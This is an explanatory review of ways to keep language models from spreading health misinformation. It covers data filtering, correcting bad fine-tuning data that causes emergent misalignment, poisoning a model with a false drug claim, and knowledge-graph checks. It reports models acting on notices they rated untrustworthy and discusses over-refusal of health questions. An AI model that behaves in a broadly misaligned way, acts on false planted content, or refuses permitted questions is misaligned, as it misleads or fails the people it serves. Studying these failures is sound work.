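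Filters work better when the unwanted subject has its own vocabulary. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter for text related to biological threats. A list of terms first picks out suspicious documents, and a classifier then examines only those. The classifier added little computation, about 0.83% of the amount used to train the model. Health misinformation has no such vocabulary. "Vaccine", "liver" and "inflammation" are as common in textbooks as in supplement advertisements, so a list of terms would send a large share of all medical writing to the classifier.

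Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine altogether from the training text of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge that their models were too small to learn, and weren't trying to prevent misinformation. They compared dropping whole documents with dropping only the medical tokens, which a small classifier had labelled. For the largest model, removing tokens set back its learning of medical text as much as cutting its training computation by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with a factor of about 30 for removing documents.

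The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, but they still answered health questions. One wrote that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. A model that has learned less medicine can therefore produce more false health claims.

Rathi and Radford also tested whether a filtered model could learn to refuse health questions. After the same refusal training, the model trained without medical tokens refused new health questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one, and it still answered ordinary requests. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. The researchers suggest that removing tokens made the task easy because the model only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones.

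Filtering training data by vocabulary wouldn't work for pseudoscience, which uses the same words as medicine. Rathi and Radford cite earlier studies in which models trained on less toxic text became worse at recognising it. Similarly, a model trained without any claims about detoxing might rarely volunteer one but also fail to recognise the idea when a user brings it up. It could perhaps still work out a good answer from what it had learned about the liver. The filter might also remove rebuttals, because a debunking article has to repeat the myth.

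Developers can also suppress the knowledge in chosen documents during pretraining instead of leaving the documents out. *DETER* (2026) reports that this makes the knowledge harder to restore by fine-tuning. But suppressing only some of the medical documents made the model worse at medicine in general, including at predicting correct exam answers. If suppressing false health pages had the same side effect, the model would also lose some accurate medical knowledge.

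### Correcting bad examples instead of deleting them

A fine-tuning set is often small enough for someone to check every example and rewrite the bad ones. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) tested whether rewriting bad examples works better than deleting them at preventing emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow training on bad advice. The experiment used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and a training set of 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and an equal number of ordinary chats.

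Epifano picked a quarter of the bad examples at random. He deleted them in one version of the training set, and in another he had a second model replace each bad answer with a correct one. He trained three models on each version and asked them 56 questions, 20 times each. With the original training set, 28.5% of the coherent answers were misaligned. The table gives the rates after he deleted or replaced different shares of the bad examples.

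| Share of bad examples changed | Misaligned answers after deletion | Misaligned answers after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Correcting a quarter of the bad examples cut misalignment by about a third, while deleting them made little difference. With only three models per version, chance could explain the gap in the first row. Correction also worked better than deletion in a newer model, Gemma 4 12B, and when the bad examples gave financial instead of medical advice.

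Simple arithmetic may explain much of this. Nearly all the medical advice in the original set was bad. Deleting a quarter of it leaves advice that is still nearly all bad, whereas correcting a quarter makes a quarter of it good. The same is true of the juice example, where 80 of 100 passages make the detox claim. Deleting 20 of those passages lowers the claim's share only to 75% (60 of 80), whereas correcting them lowers it to 60% (60 of 100).

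Other versions of the experiment suggest that misalignment falls because of the correct content. When Epifano reworded a tenth of the bad answers but kept their claims, misalignment did not fall. When he deleted a quarter of the bad examples and added as many good answers to new medical questions, the misalignment rate was 23.1%, between the rates for deletion and correction. Good answers therefore help even if they don't address the original mistakes.

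Epifano measured false health advice as well as misalignment on unrelated subjects. Another model scored answers to 200 medical questions that he had kept out of training, rating them from 0 to 100 against good answers. Correcting a quarter of the bad examples raised the score by 17.3 points, and deleting them raised it by 4.5. Standard medical exams didn't detect the damage, as in the poisoning experiment, because every version scored within one point of the undamaged model.

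Training on corrected answers can also repair a model that has already learned the bad advice. A short round with 1,712 corrected answers lowered misalignment from 28.5% to 2.4%, and good answers to other medical questions worked equally well. The same amount of training on ordinary chat lowered it only to 14.9%. But the repaired models' medical answers still scored more than ten points below those of the original model, and Epifano did not test whether the repair would survive further training.

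The main drawback of correction is that somebody has to know the right answer. Epifano's rewriting model was cheap, but another model still classified 14 of its 1,712 corrections as bad advice. That error rate of 0.8% is low for a training set in which half the answers were bad. It would matter more to a developer who rewrote thousands of doubtful answers in an otherwise sound training set.

Correction may also work better than filtering in pretraining. Epifano cites a 2025 study by Maini and colleagues in which rephrasing unsafe text protected a model against attacks better than removing it. A developer might similarly add notes on the evidence to wellness articles, so that the model still learns what detox sellers claim but also learns what the evidence shows.

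### Tracing the examples that do the damage

Developers who can't rewrite all their training data can use *training data attribution* to decide where to start. It estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. One common method calculates how the behaviour would change if a single example counted slightly more in training. Researchers can test these estimates by removing the highest-ranked examples, retraining the model and checking whether the behaviour becomes rarer.

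Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested the effect of removing training examples from sets of wrong advice on careers, cars and education. A model trained on the wrong career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed that rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%, presumably because the remaining examples were worse on average.

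Some bad examples do more harm than others, but even the most harmful fifth accounts for only a small part of the total harm. Rankings of the examples by harm also differed between models, and each ranking worked best on the model that produced it. A developer who switches to a new model might therefore have to trace the harmful examples again.

Tracing a model's behavior back to its training examples can be slow. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, sped it up by using a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". Their fastest method scores each training example by how strongly it activates that direction. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for the standard method. On datasets that included bad medical advice, the faster methods were often about as good as the standard one at finding examples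 to remove.

Developers may not need tracing when the advice is plainly bad. Epifano found that asking a model which answers looked most harmful cost a few dollars and picked better examples to correct than his tracing did. Paulo and colleagues found the opposite when they removed examples instead of correcting them. Dropping those that a safety classifier rated most harmful hardly changed misalignment. The two experiments used different models, subjects and remedies, so either result could be typical. Tracing should be most useful for subtle errors, which a model reading the text might miss.

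### Checking an answer against a knowledge graph

Other safeguards check the answer after the model has generated it. Alber, Oermann and colleagues built a program that checks their poisoned models' answers against a *knowledge graph*, a database of facts stored as linked pairs, such as a drug and the condition it treats. For example, Han and colleagues planted in a model the false claim that nitroprusside treats high blood sugar. The program would first recognise the medical terms in this claim, "nitroprusside" and "high blood sugar". It would then form the relation between them, "treats", and look for it in the graph. The graph should link nitroprusside to high blood pressure but not to high blood sugar, so the program would flag the claim.

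The screen caught 91.9% of harmful answers (its sensitivity) when the team tested it on 1,000 random passages, according to Hackaday's *Examining the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Data Poisoning* (2025). NYU Langone adds that the screen works with any model, in nearly real time, on consumer hardware.

Artsi and colleagues give its F1 score as 85.7%. F1 combines sensitivity (R) with precision (P), the share of flags that are right:

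F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The screen's F1 of 0.857 and sensitivity of 0.919 imply a precision of about 0.80, so about one flag in five was wrong. The share of wrong flags would probably be higher in ordinary use. If half of the 1,000 test passages were harmful, the screen wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. If only 50 of 1,000 passages from a better chatbot were harmful, a screen with the same error rates would flag about 260 passages, only 46 of them correctly.

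The screen treats any claim it can't verify as possible misinformation, so it will flag a true finding that is too new to be in the graph. It can also miss false lifestyle claims such as "A cold shower resets your body", which may not contain a recognisable pair of medical terms to look up. A graph of simple pairs also can't show that a dose is ten times too high, or that otherwise correct instructions for removing a splinter are wrong for a woman with diabetes.

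*Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes FAITH, a program that labels a claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the score if the graph doesn't contain its terms. This avoids lowering an answer's score for including new findings, but an answer full of invented terms could go unchecked.

FAITH can also score claims that don't appear directly in the graph. It matches different names for the same thing, then finds the shortest path of facts between the two terms. The score, from −1 to 1, depends on how well the links on that path fit the claim. The type of link matters because a drug can be directly linked to a disease as a treatment or as something that patients with the disease must avoid. The graph in the paper has 3.4 million concepts and more than 23 million relationships.

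Twenty British clinicians rated answers to 16 medical questions, and FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with their ratings. The other automatic measures had much lower correlations, but FAITH did not match the clinicians closely enough to replace one. When the clinicians marked the worst claim in an answer, it was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims 83.6% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues then tried two ways of handling low-scoring answers. The system either withheld the answer or retrieved facts from the graph and had the model answer again. Both methods improved GPT-4o's results on medical exam questions. But withholding improves accuracy partly because the system answers fewer questions, and in these tests it withheld between 5% and 50% of its answers.

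### Answering from vetted sources

A developer can also limit retrieval to sources that somebody has checked, such as clinical guidelines and a hospital's own leaflets. A chatbot that worked this way would not have found bixonimania, and users could open the source behind an answer. Editors could correct a page in minutes without retraining the model. But this approach depends on the judgment of the people who choose the sources, since Adams also selected his and considers them the best in the world.

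Even with a good collection, the program may retrieve the wrong page, as often happened in Deka and Singh's tests, and give a bad answer. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) gives the example of a poorly chosen passage that can appear to support the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections, when aspirin can cause them to develop Reye's syndrome, a rare and serious illness. The paper therefore adds a check against a knowledge graph to the usual comparison between the answer and the passage.

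Models also tend to follow whatever evidence they receive. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) tested models with deliberately falsified medical evidence. The evidence often misled them, and none of the 1,600 answers checked was a refusal. This tendency is useful when the source is a sound guideline, since the developer wants the model to follow it over a myth from its training data. But it also makes the system's safety depend heavily on keeping bad documents out.

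Vetting a chatbot's sources takes staff time and limits what the chatbot can discuss. Guidelines mostly cover recognised treatments, while many people want to know about products such as a powder they recently saw on Instagram. If the vetted collection has no page on a product, the chatbot must either decline to answer or rely on what it learned in training.

### Making models more sceptical

In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that recognises false information also avoids acting on it. They wrote 196 false notices, mostly about schedules, payments and passwords, and paired each with a genuine one. Each of five models first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. A simulated user then asked the model to follow the notice, using simulated tools such as a payment system.

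In *Beyond Belief*, models often carried out requests that they had just rated untrustworthy. Depending on the model, they acted on 27% to 99% of the notices they rated 3 or less. Sambara and colleagues found a similar gap between what GPT-5 corrected and what it advised. None of the 196 notices in *Beyond Belief* made a health claim, so it is only indirect evidence about medical advice.

The simplest remedy was a warning in the prompt that the information might be misleading. The table shows how often each model acted on false and genuine notices, with and without the warning.

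| Model | False notices, no warning | False notices, warning | Genuine notices, no warning | Genuine notices, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

Gemini became much safer, but it stopped carrying out almost half of the genuine requests it had handled before. Adding examples of misleading messages worked no better than the plain warning.

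Asking for a credibility rating was itself a safeguard. When the researchers left that step out, the models acted on false notices 15 percentage points more often on average. In Chen and colleagues' test with drug names, prompting the models to recall the relevant fact first gave similar protection. A developer could easily add such a step, though answers would be slower.

Fine-tuning had a larger effect. The researchers trained two models on 249 false notices paired with refusals and 249 genuine ones paired with the correct action, then tested them on 204 real scams and false claims. Llama acted on 27% of these, compared with 97% for a version trained only on genuine notices. Gemma 2 9B acted on 16% instead of 99%, but it also handled fewer genuine requests correctly (84% instead of 99%). Without the rating step, Llama acted on 71% and Gemma on 44%.

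### The cost of refusing

A chatbot that refused every question about supplements would never repeat a myth about them, but it would also withhold facts that people need. Suppose a woman who takes the contraceptive pill asks how much St John's wort to take for low mood. The herb can make the pill less effective. If the chatbot refuses to answer, it doesn't warn her, and she can still buy the herb at a pharmacy. A chatbot that answered directly would first explain the interaction, then suggest that she speak to a pharmacist or doctor before taking the herb, and ask how long she has felt low.

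A refusal protects someone only if the source they turn to next is wrong less often than the chatbot. Someone with a nutrition question could easily turn to one of the influencers Shine and Minehan studied. Someone else might call a pharmacist and get a better answer than any chatbot would give. There seems to be no direct evidence about where people go after a refusal, so the fear that it sends them to worse sources is plausible but untested.

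Models rarely refuse medical questions outright. *HealMed* (2026) put 400 open medical questions to four models in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the time, GPT-5.4 0.06%, and Gemini 3 Flash never. Nearly all of GPT-4o's refusals were in Swahili and Zulu, so over-caution may mainly affect people who have fewer alternatives. The study counted only explicit refusals that gave no useful information, so it may have missed replies that avoided the question without openly refusing. The benchmark also wasn't designed around supplements or alternative medicine.

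Some tests check directly for over-caution. *CLINIC* (2025) uses safe questions that contain alarming words, such as a request to define the lethal dose of morphine. A crude filter might block that question, though a nursing student could have good reason to ask it.

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) presents a benchmark of high-risk medical questions that a model can pass by refusing to give the harmful details, by giving a caution and pointing to medical care, or by offering general guidance while acknowledging uncertainty. This is a better standard for health questions than counting refusals, because a model also gets credit for telling people something useful.

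A chatbot should still refuse to write an article about a fake trial for someone who wants to sell a cure, since a correction would be no use to them and the article could mislead others. If someone sincerely asks which foods flush toxins from the liver, a correction is usually better. The chatbot should start by saying plainly that no food does this and that the liver breaks down many harmful substances itself. It can then ask why the person is worried, because yellow skin or a swollen abdomen would need a doctor's attention.

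Correcting users has its own risks. The model may be wrong, and fine-tuning it to challenge users may lead it to challenge people who are right. It may also repeat the myth later in its answer. If it corrects the idea of flushing toxins in one sentence and then lists ten "liver-cleansing" foods, the user will probably remember the list.
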